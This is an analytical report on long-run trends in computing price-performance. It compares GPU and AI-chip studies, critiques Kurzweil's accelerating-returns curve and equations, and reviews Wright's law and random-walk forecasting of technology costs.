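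### Graphics processors

Earlier studies of graphics processors had also found slow progress. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected launch prices and peak speeds from Wikipedia for processors from Nvidia and AMD, the two leading makers. Its *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) concluded that the price of the cheapest 32-bit arithmetic was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years. A second dataset, based on measured performance, gave 12 years. Over the previous 25 years, a tenfold fall had taken about four years.

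Grace (2017), who reported the result for AI Impacts, described the data as "a real mess". She noted that a chart covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude still looks convincing even if each point is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Judging whether the trend has changed in the past five years requires far better data, because errors that large would hide the answer.

The research organisation Epoch AI later assembled a larger dataset of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* found that 32-bit operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years). Previous estimates of the doubling time for graphics processors ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

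Much of the difference between Epoch AI's and AI Impacts' estimates comes from which processors they counted. When Epoch AI kept only the processor with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years, or a tenfold gain in 9.8 years. That nearly matches the faster end of AI Impacts' range, which also described the cheapest computation on sale. The processors with the best price-performance improved more slowly than the average processor.

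Growth also slowed within this dataset. Coyle and Hampton fitted the same 470 processors with a break in 2015 and found that the doubling time lengthened from 2.1 years before the break to 3.7 years after it. Epoch AI's figure of 2.46 years comes from fitting a single exponential, which averages the two periods.

These studies give every GPU model the same weight, including gaming cards that few AI developers buy. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only the chips Nvidia sold for data centres from 2007 to 2025. It includes 102 models, with launch prices for about two-thirds of them. Operations per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic rose 41% a year, doubling every two years, even though launch prices rose about 15% a year.

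### Chips sold and rented since 2023

Epoch AI's 2026 series is based on estimated purchases rather than a list of available models. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the total peak performance of the AI chips sold by the total price paid for them. The series covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon.

Fitting an exponential to the 12 quarters gives growth in performance per dollar of 49% a year (90% interval 36 to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went on Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200. Nvidia then introduced its Blackwell generation, and performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for 79% of spending.

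The record therefore looks more like one large step than an exponential, and the fitted rate of 49% a year depends partly on where the step falls. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter and the last, or 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because the early quarters are flat and the rise comes late. A company that bought H100s throughout gained only about 8% a year in performance per dollar, from inflation and a gradual fall in the estimated price. The rest of the improvement came from new designs and changes in which chips people bought.

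Three years also cover very few chip generations, so one more generation that improved less or arrived a year late could lower the estimate considerably. The interval of 36 to 66% reflects scatter among the 12 quarters and does not account for this possibility.

The price of renting existing chips rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April that H100 rental prices had risen 40% as demand for AI services surged. At that increase, a dollar rents 29% less computation. The report also said that the same demand had sharply raised memory chip prices.

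Prices kept rising into the autumn. IntuitionLabs compared providers' price lists in August and October 2026. Amazon's rate for reserved blocks of H100 time rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour, and the cloud company Runpod raised its price from $3.29 to $3.99. Both increases reversed part of a decline in 2025.

Across the whole market, the change in rental prices varied with the age of the chip. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers advertise. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but much of that increase may reflect a change in which chips were on offer, since the group includes Nvidia's B300, which came out only in 2025.

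Rents respond to shortages much faster than engineers can change a chip's design. A rise over a few months is therefore weak evidence about the long-run trend in hardware, but it affects how much computation AI developers can afford. Epoch AI's series of purchases ends before these increases, so its 49% is not an estimate of the rate for 2026.

### Why the series disagree

The recent estimates run from almost no progress to a doubling in less than two years:

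| Series | Period | What it compares with price | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | CPU benchmark scores, average of four | 3% | 21 years |
| AI Impacts | To 2017 | Peak 32-bit speed, cheapest graphics processors | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Epoch AI, models released | 2006–2021 | Peak 32-bit speed, all graphics processors | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Peak 32-bit speed, Nvidia data-centre chips | 31% | 2.5 years |
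| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Peak 16-bit speed, Nvidia data-centre chips | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, chips sold | 2023–2025 | Peak speed, adjusted for number length | 49% | 1.7 years |

The rate of improvement can vary substantially with number precision. In data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, operations per dollar grow about 31-fold per decade for 16-bit arithmetic and about 15-fold for 32-bit. For 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, chips with few 64-bit units improved only 4.9% a year, or 1.6-fold per decade. Nvidia devoted more of each chip to the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, and in 2017 it added tensor cores, units that multiply small tables of numbers in one step. Part of the 16-bit improvement therefore comes from specialising chips for AI.

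Switching precision partway through a series inflates the rate even more. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, describes a 1,000-fold gain in AI performance between 2016 and 2024, or about 138% a year. The 2016 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, while the 2024 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Halving the length of a number usually doubles the speed, so the shorter numbers account for a factor of about four and the skipped zeros for another two. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. Epoch AI's series of chips sold largely avoids this problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as a gain.

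All the graphics-processor series except AI Impacts' second dataset use peak speed, which a manufacturer calculates from the chip's design. Real programs run more slowly, often because the chip has to wait for data from memory. A constant shortfall would not change the growth rate, and AI Impacts assumed the shortfall was roughly constant. Data from Del Sozzo and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because the rate at which chips can move data to and from memory rose only about 8% a year per dollar, against 41% for 16-bit arithmetic. For a program that spends most of its time waiting for memory, performance per dollar would have grown at a rate much closer to 8%.

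Prices are almost as uncertain as speeds. Nvidia usually announces no official price for its leading data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues left out about a third of their models because they had no price for them. Epoch AI estimated what buyers paid when each chip began to ship in volume. For most chips it used that price for the whole period, so its figures for them leave out later discounts.

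The seller's profit also affects measured prices. Nvidia's customers pay its margin, while Google designs its own chips and pays manufacturing partners to make them. Using the price each owner paid, Epoch AI found that Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in late 2025. Part of that advantage exists because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. If Google's share of the market grew, average performance per dollar would rise even if no chip improved.

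Inflation has a smaller effect. Epoch AI's 49% would be 45% without an inflation adjustment, because later dollars are worth less. Del Sozzo and colleagues used unadjusted prices, so their 41% would be somewhat higher in constant dollars.

Most recent series also count only the purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, adjusts for inflation but leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Nordhaus included running costs, which were a substantial part of the total for many of his machines. If a chart joined his series to a modern one, the definition of cost would change at the join, and part of any bend there would come from the new definition rather than from the technology.

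## Kurzweil's curve of accelerating price-performance

Ray Kurzweil drew the best-known chart joining early calculating machines to modern chips. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic vertical axis. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Because the growth rate kept rising, he concluded that the curve was a double exponential.

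Kurzweil explained the acceleration by positive feedback. Engineers use the best tools of one generation to build the next, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money into it. He called this the law of accelerating returns and applied it to biological evolution as well as to machines. His evidence for the broader law was that the milestones he listed, from the first cells to the wheel and the World Wide Web, come closer together towards the present.

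*Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter from 2025, argues that lists of milestones like Kurzweil's mostly reflect how much more people know about recent history. His list omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway, none of which fits the pattern. Economic data do not show general acceleration either. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), US productivity rose 112% between 1950 and 1984 but only 73% between 1985 and 2019. The computing chart is better evidence than the milestones because its vertical axis shows a measured quantity.

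### A chain of S-curves

The chart spans five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil held that each one improves exponentially until it exhausts its potential and another replaces it. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, and in 2001 he expected it to end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. He expected a sixth technology to continue the trend.

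A chain of S-curves can produce a plain exponential rather than a double exponential. Suppose each technology ends up 1,000 times as good as the last, and a new one takes over every 20 years. Since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, performance doubles every two years on average. For a double exponential, the replacements must come at shorter and shorter intervals, or each must bring a larger gain than the last. In *transcending moores law* (2009), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, an admirer of Kurzweil's chart, described the same chain of S-curves and concluded that computation follows "a pure exponential". Five technologies also provide only four replacements, which is little evidence about when the next will come.

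The physicist Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that there are no true exponentials, only S-curves. He is probably right in the long run, since physical growth eventually meets a limit, but a forecaster can't use his argument to predict when this trend will slow.

Dividing performance by price can also make a curve bend upwards. Suppose performance grows 20% a year throughout, while the price of a machine stays constant for a decade and then falls 20% a year. Performance per dollar grows 20% a year for the first decade and 50% a year after that. An upward bend in such a chart may therefore reflect a change in pricing that might not happen again.

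### The equations

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the feedback argument into equations. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is knowledge of how to build computers, t is time, and c₁ to c₄ are constants. The simplest version is

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

If engineers know twice as much, their computers are twice as good, and computers that are twice as good add to knowledge twice as fast. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is the plain exponential W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

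Kurzweil then added N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both N and V:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)·W.

Dividing by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀·exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)).

The appendix also considers dW/dt = W^a. If a is greater than 1, W grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at a finite date. With a = 2 and W = 1 at the start, the solution is W = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1. With a = 1.1 and the same starting value, W becomes infinite at t = 10. Kurzweil rejected this version because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because he thought the data matched a double exponential. The limit on matter and energy would eventually stop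 a double exponential too, so only the data favour his curve over the hyperbola.

A third derivation starts from the value of a network, which Kurzweil argued is proportional to n·log n for n users. He added a similar term for knowledge, giving dW/dt = W + W·ln W, whose solution is again a double exponential. However, ln W depends on the unit used to measure knowledge, so changing the unit changes the predicted growth. Kurzweil also doesn't explain in the appendix why knowledge should behave like a network.

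### Testing the assumptions

Kurzweil called V = c₁W conservative because innovations usually multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each triple a computer's speed, together they make it nine times as fast. But if V grew exponentially with knowledge in this way, the equations would make V infinite at a finite date, a result he rejected.

Knowledge could also have diminishing returns. Suppose V = c₁W^p, with p below 1, so that doubling knowledge less than doubles performance. If N still grows exponentially, V eventually follows a plain exponential, growing p/(1 − p) times as fast as N. If p is above 1, W becomes infinite at a finite date. The equations give a lasting double exponential only when p is exactly 1.

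The history of chips suggests diminishing returns to research. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold, doubling roughly every two years. *Machines of Loving Grace* cites economists at Stanford and MIT who found that investment in semiconductor research rose 18-fold over the same period. In Kurzweil's equations the growth rate is proportional to N, so an 18-fold rise in N should have cut the doubling time to about six weeks, but it stayed at about two years.

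The version with diminishing returns can match these figures. If research effort grows about 7% a year and p is 0.84, performance doubles about every two years. The comparison is approximate because transistor counts differ from computation per dollar, and because Kurzweil's N covers all spending on computing, which he put at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005.

N also grows at a fixed rate in the equations, regardless of how good computers become. This conflicts with the 2001 essay, in which people spend more on a technology because it has become more cost-effective. If N rises as any positive power of V, then dW/dt is proportional to a power of W greater than 1, and W again becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's verbal argument therefore implies hyperbolic growth, and he gets a double exponential only by leaving part of the feedback out of the equations. Spending on computing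 cannot outgrow the economy forever. If N stopped growing, his equations would return to a plain exponential.

The remaining assumption, that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, is implausible for the first half of the chart. Vacuum tubes came from work on radio and telephony, which did not depend on better adding machines. Even today, faster computers are not enough to improve chips. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the Berkeley engineer Tsu-Jae King Liu points out that progress still requires new ideas and that the complexity of chips also grows exponentially.

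### The fitted formula

The 2005 appendix also gives a formula for the twentieth-century data, in which S is calculations per second per $1,000. The appendix prints its exponents badly, but the following form reproduces all three of the dates that Kurzweil derived:

S = 10^(6.00·(20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900 the main exponent is 6.00 − 11.00 = −5, so $1,000 buys one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day. In 2000 it is 20.40 − 11.00 = 9.4, so $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations per second. Kurzweil assumed that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that there are 10 billion people.

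| Milestone | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's date | Formula's value for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain for $1,000 | 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| One brain for one cent | 10²¹ | 2037 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 10²⁶ | 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

The curve is so steep that these dates depend little on the estimate for the brain. Kurzweil thought simulating every connection between neurons would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times more than 10¹⁶, but the formula reaches that level in 2031, less than nine years after it reaches 10¹⁶.

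To find the doubling time, take the logarithm of the formula:

log₁₀ S = 6·3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

Differentiating shows that log₁₀ S rises each year by

6·(ln 3.4/100)·3.4^((year − 1900)/100) = 0.0734·3.4^((year − 1900)/100).

In 2023 the last factor is 3.4^1.23 = 4.51, so log₁₀ S rises by 0.331 a year. Doubling S adds 0.301 to log₁₀ S, so it takes 0.301/0.331 = 0.91 years. The same calculation gives doubling times of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.66 in 2049.

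These figures agree well with the doubling times in the 2001 essay but poorly with the equations. The formula's growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, or about 1.2% a year. Since the equations make the growth rate proportional to N, they imply that resources for computing also grew only 1.2% a year, although computing went from a minor office expense to a trillion-dollar industry in that century. The formula is therefore best treated as a curve fitted to data, with little support from the accompanying theory.

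### The formula against later hardware

The formula predicts about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023. The table compares this with the peak speeds of four chips available that year. Nvidia's H100 cost about $30,600, its RTX 4090 gaming card $1,600 and AMD's RX 7600 gaming card $270. Google rents out its TPU v5e instead of selling it, so the price of $4,730 is an estimate.

| Chip and operation | Operations per second per $1,000 | Formula's prediction divided by this | Year the formula reached this level |
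|---|---|---|---|
| H100, general 32-bit | 2.2 × 10¹² | 4,900 | 2011 |
| RTX 4090, general 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 210 | 2016 |
| H100, 8-bit | 6.5 × 10¹³ | 170 | 2016 |
| RX 7600, general 32-bit | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 135 | 2016 |
| TPU v5e, 8-bit | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 130 | 2016 |
| RTX 4090, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 26 | 2019 |
| RTX 4090, 8-bit, skipping zeros | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 13 | 2020 |

The gap varies almost 400-fold with the chip and operation, but every chip in the table falls short of the formula. The 8-bit figures favor the formula because Kurzweil's chart counted the instructions of general-purpose machines, while these chips reach their 8-bit speeds only when multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers. The last row favors it even more because it also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

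The miss looks smaller when measured in years. On ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, the chips of 2023 were about four to seven years behind the formula. For 2025, the formula predicts 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second per $1,000. According to Epoch AI's data, the average AI chip sold late that year delivered about 2 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second per $1,000, a 250-fold gap, compared with 170-fold for the H100 in 2023.

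Hardware did not even sustain the growth rate the formula gives for 2000. A constant doubling time of 1.2 years from 2000 would have produced 1.4 × 10¹⁵ by 2023, more than any chip in the table. A slower exponential would have been much more accurate. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that processor instructions per second per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years. Growth at that rate from the formula's 2008 value gives 1.5 × 10¹⁴ for 2023, near the middle of the range for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic.

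Kurzweil's forecast in the main text of his book was more cautious than the formula in its appendix. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that he expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, a level the formula reaches at the end of 2025. Even on the slower forecast, price-performance would have to double about every nine months to get from 2 × 10¹⁴ at the end of 2025 to 10¹⁷ by the end of 2032.

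### Why the curve can still look on trend

Jurvetson's 2024 update of the chart covers 128 years and a 10²¹-fold improvement in computation per dollar. Each mark on its vertical axis is 100 times the one below, so a hundredfold shortfall is only one step out of about ten. A five-year delay shifts a chip sideways by only 4% of the chart's width. Someone who adds the RX 7600 by eye can easily judge it to be on trend, although it falls short of the formula by a factor of 135.

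An error that is hard to see on the chart can become large in a forecast. The formula predicts a 260-fold gain in computation per dollar from 2023 to 2030, while a constant doubling time of 2.5 years gives a sevenfold gain.

Jurvetson's chart also shows only the best machines. By his account, thousands of others would lie below the line, including everything Intel had made in the previous 15 years. His recent points move from graphics processors to chips designed for AI, and he notes that Nvidia optimised the H100 generation for 8-bit arithmetic. The type of operation being counted therefore changes along the curve. His final point, for a Mythic chip, is a prediction for 2026 that assumes a newer manufacturing process. Jurvetson nevertheless advised businesses to plan for another 20 years of the trend.

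Kurzweil published his own update the same year in *The Singularity is Nearer*. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that the book's data run from Konrad Zuse's Z2 of 1939 to Google's TPU v5e of 2023, and that the latest value is two orders of magnitude below the 2005 prediction. It also reports that the book makes no numerical forecasts of price-performance.

By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought 0.0000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 130 billion in 2023, an average doubling time of about 1.5 years. The 2005 formula gives almost the same average, but only because the 1939 machine, the Z2, was also below the curve, by a factor of about 70. Comparing only the first and last machines therefore hides the recent shortfall, and it cannot show whether the doubling time has become shorter, as a double exponential requires.

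### Tuomi's criticism and the choice of machines

Ilkka Tuomi argued that people who draw such charts have too much freedom to choose and date their data. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, he examined the transistor counts of Intel's processors and found no regular doubling. The count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, about every 33 months after the 80386, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The count then jumped when Intel moved fast memory onto the processor chip. A 1998 Celeron had 7.5 million transistors, and a version with built-in memory, released a few months later, had 19 million.

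Chart makers can also choose different dates for the same product. The 16-kilobit memory chip went on sale in 1976, but Tuomi notes that a chart based on shipments might place it in 1983. Under Kurzweil's formula, price-performance rises about 23-fold in seven years at that period's rate, so the choice of date could move a machine from well above the curve to well below it. Most charts of Moore's law don't state which date they use.

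Kurzweil's reply defended exponential growth against linear growth, which Tuomi had not proposed. The 2001 essay contains a stronger answer, that speed per dollar is a better measure than transistor counts because it includes improvements in computer design. Irregular doubling times also do not in themselves contradict a double exponential. But a double exponential requires the doubling time to shorten, and in Tuomi's data it lengthened until Intel added the memory.

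The choice of machines matters most in the early decades. Kurzweil plotted famous machines, which may not have been typical of their time or the best value. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 gives a 10,000-fold gain, but the average rate would be the same if nearly all of that gain came after 1940. Nordhaus's data show a sharp break during the Second World War, which suggests that nearly all of it did come after 1940.

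Nagy and colleagues used a stricter rule in their 2011 study of six technology records, keeping only machines that beat every earlier one. On the Bayesian information criterion, Kurzweil's double exponential did worse than a hyperbola in four of the six records, though by too little to rule it out. They thought it might still predict best. For computation per dollar, hardware from the following decade and a half provided evidence against the double exponential.

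### The case for the longer view

Kurzweil's defenders argue that a slow trend measured over ten or fifteen years shows only one technology nearing the top of its S-curve. A study of graphics processors alone cannot show what will replace them. Someone who had measured only the last years of vacuum tubes would have missed the effect of transistors. Nagy and colleagues also quote Jurvetson's warning that dividing a long record into segments is "too tempting a source of bias".

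The evidence available in 2005 gave this view some support. Nagy and colleagues rejected a plain exponential in all six of their records, and Nordhaus found that progress had accelerated after 1985. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites an estimate that the world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. The doubling time for capacity therefore fell from 1.3 years to 1.0, although capacity also rises when people buy more computers.

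The argument is weaker for the period since 2005. Those two decades are longer than the windows that defenders object to, and they include the shift from general-purpose processors to graphics processors and then to AI chips. Jurvetson credits these design changes with continuing the trend, yet price-performance still fell behind the formula. Plain exponential forecasts would not always have been too low, either. In Nordhaus's data, growth slowed over the four decades after 1945, so a forecaster who kept extending the previous decade's rate would have predicted too much growth.

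A new technology could still produce a sudden jump, as electronics did in the 1940s, but price-performance would have to rise a millionfold between the end of 2025 and the start of 2035 to return to the formula. That means doubling every five to six months. Lower profit margins would help, because price-performance depends on prices as well as engineering. But even at a tenth of its 2023 price, the H100 would have had one-seventeenth of the price-performance the formula gives for that year.

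Energy is a harder constraint. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that ordinary chips can perform at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. At that limit, the $1,000 computer that Kurzweil's formula predicts for 2037 would draw about 210 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost as much as the computer itself every two days. The $1,000 computer predicted for 2049 would need about 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Following the curve that far at a usable cost would require a different technology, such as reversible circuits.

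## Cost and cumulative production across many technologies

Nordhaus and Kurzweil tracked computing power over time. Wright's law instead relates a product's cost to the number of units already made. Researchers have tested both approaches on dozens of technologies, including beer, plastics, solar panels and transistors.

### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that when a plant keeps building the same model of airplane, the cost of each plane falls as a power of the total number built so far:

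c = a·Z^(−b)

Here c is the cost of the latest plane, Z is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first plane and b is a positive constant. Every doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fixed share, 1 − 2^(−b), known as the learning rate. Wright found a rate of about 20%, which makes b about 0.32.

If the first plane takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000, the hundredth about 22,700 and the thousandth about 10,800. A plant that steadily builds ten planes a month reaches the hundredth after ten months but needs another 90 to reach the thousandth, so the labour per plane falls more slowly over time.

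Wright later ran US aircraft production during the Second World War and, according to *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020), reputedly used his own law to forecast its costs. The 20% figure became a rule of thumb, but in their 2017 study of experience curves (another name for Wright's law), Lafond and colleagues suspect that the early examples were unrepresentative. Their estimates for 51 technologies imply learning rates of about 5% for wind turbines, 23% for solar modules, 38% for DRAM memory chips and 45% for transistors. The estimate for milk is 83%, but this is an extrapolation, because cumulative milk output did not double in the 78 years of data.

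### Six laws and 62 technologies

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to compare Wright's law with five alternatives. In all six laws, the logarithm of cost is a linear function of one or two other variables. They collected every record they could find that covered at least ten consecutive years, included both production and cost (or price), and kept the same unit throughout. The 62 records run for 10 to 39 years.

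| Law | Variables that determine log cost | Performance on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Log of cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | The same, one year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore, general form | Time | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Log of annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Logs of annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
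| Nordhaus | Time and log of cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

Goddard's law attributes falling costs to economies of scale, so unit cost depends on how much is produced this year, regardless of how much was produced before. It forecast worse than Wright's law at short horizons, so past production seems to help predict costs in a way that current production alone does not. But the gap was small, and few technologies in the database had falling annual output, which is needed to test Goddard's law properly.

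Forecast errors grow with the horizon. Forecasts made from nearly the same data also tend to miss in the same direction, so thousands of errors contain much less information than their number suggests. To rank the laws, Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's formula for its poor forecasts, then modelled the square root of each absolute logarithmic error as a linear function of the horizon. The model had a separate intercept and slope for each law, let them vary randomly by technology, and allowed for correlation between neighbouring errors.

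The square root of the error grew by about 0.025 a year. At that rate, a forecast that is typically wrong by a factor of two would be wrong by a factor of about 4.3 at a horizon ten years longer. Wright's law had a small advantage over Moore's law, and the difference in slope was of borderline statistical significance. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to predict.

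Wright's and Moore's laws nearly tied because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and under Sahal's identity the two laws then describe the same cost history. Nagy and colleagues checked this by estimating Wright's exponent directly, and it closely matched the ratio of the rate of cost decline to the rate of production growth. The database had too few technologies with irregular production to show whether time and production explain costs equally well.

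The study also found that many products outside information technology improved exponentially, though more slowly. This answers a remark by Bill Gates, quoted in the study, that such improvement is rare outside that field. In a closely related set of data, transistor costs fell about 39% a year, while most chemicals became 2% to 11% cheaper each year.

### Moore's law as a random walk

Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line to all the past data and read their forecasts off that line, even when the latest price was far above or below it. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price instead. With y as the natural logarithm of cost, their basic model is

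y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t,

where μ is the average yearly step and n_t is a random shock of typical size K. In the trend-line model a shock disappears the following year, whereas in the random walk it is permanent. If a shortage makes a product 20% more expensive this year, every later forecast rises by 20% too. To estimate μ from m yearly changes, one needs only the first and last prices, because everything in between cancels out:

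μ̂ = (y_t − y_(t−m))/m.

Errors in forecasts τ years ahead are larger in practice than the formula K²·(τ + τ²/m) implies, because forecasters also have to estimate K from the same short record of m yearly changes. This raises the expected squared error, relative to the estimated K², by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 with five yearly changes but only 1.06 with 37.

Shocks in neighbouring years also tend to go in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond model this as n_t = v_t + θ·v_(t−1), where n_t is the shock in year t, the v's are independent, and θ is the share of one year's v that carries over into the next year's shock. At long horizons, this correlation multiplies the squared forecast error by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9 when θ is 0.63.

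Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 improving technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. With independent shocks, the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the actual ones. With correlated shocks (θ = 0.63), it matched the actual errors at nearly every horizon. However, they chose 0.63 to produce that match, and their estimates of θ from the individual price records average only about 0.25. Some of the extra error may therefore come from something else, such as real changes in the rate of progress.

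Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with longer histories, up to the maximum of 16 yearly changes in their main comparison, as one would expect if rates of progress are fairly stable. More than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, but few of the records are long enough to test this well.

In their 38 years of transistor data, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.50 a year on average, with K = 0.24. The table uses these figures to forecast how many times cheaper a transistor should become, giving 95% ranges that assume θ = 0.63 and treat K as known. The last column shows how much wider each range would be if the forecast were based on only five yearly changes with the same average and K.

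| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range from 37 yearly changes | Range from 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 2.8 to 53 | 1.8 to 81 |
| 10 | 148 | 16 to 1,400 | 5.2 to 4,200 |
| 20 | 22,000 | 630 to 770,000 | 47 to 10 million |

Even with almost four decades of data, the top of the ten-year range is 90 times the bottom. Transistors per dollar double every 2.5 years at the slow end and every year at the fast end. Epoch AI's estimate for graphics processors, a doubling every 2.46 years, is close to the slow end, although it measures computation per dollar rather than transistors per dollar. For DRAM chips, with an average step of −0.45 and K = 0.38, the ten-year range runs from 2.5 to 3,200 times cheaper.

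Computing hardware has such wide ranges partly because it improves quickly. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Solar modules, whose price fell about 10% a year, had a K of only 0.15, but Farmer and Lafond still gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Comparing the two laws' errors

Lafond and colleagues then treated Wright's law in the same way. In their model, the yearly change in log cost is a constant ω times the yearly change in the log of cumulative production, plus a shock of typical size σ. If X stands for those yearly changes in log production, the expected squared error is

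σ²·(τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²)).

When production grows at a constant rate r, the fraction becomes (rτ)²/(m·r²) = τ²/m, so the formula is the same as for Moore's law. Irregular past growth makes the denominator larger and the forecast more accurate, because it gives a better estimate of how cost responds to production.

Cumulative production rarely grows irregularly enough to help much, because adding up all past output smooths out good and bad years. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate rule for this smoothing. If annual output grows 10% a year on average, the variance of cumulative output's growth rate is only about a twentieth that of annual output's. Even in an industry with large booms and slumps, cumulative output can therefore grow at a nearly constant rate.

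In the hindcasts, the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. Its advantage was small even though the researchers supplied it with the true figures for later production.

Neither law clearly fits computing hardware better. For transistors, the typical unexplained yearly change in log cost was 0.226 under Wright's law and 0.240 under Moore's. For hard disks, it was 0.364 under Wright's law and 0.314 under Moore's.

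A 2008 study by Stephan Alberth had found Wright's law far superior. Lafond and colleagues' larger comparison makes that result look like an exception, but their sample has problems. It comes from published experience curves, so it may omit products whose costs never followed one, and many of the records are for chemicals from one consulting firm's 1972 book. For most products, the researchers also had to estimate how much manufacturers had made before the data begin.

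### Does production lower cost?

The choice between the laws has little effect on a forecast if production keeps growing as before. It matters a great deal to a government considering whether to subsidise production to make a technology cheaper, because Wright's law gives a reason for the subsidy only if production causes the fall in cost.

A convincing experience curve can arise without any learning. Suppose that cost falls 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production, that rising incomes increase sales by 5% a year, and that each 1% cut in price increases sales by another 2%. Sales, and eventually cumulative output, then grow by about 25% a year. A plot of log cost against log cumulative output has a slope of −0.10/0.25 = −0.4, an apparent learning rate of 24%.

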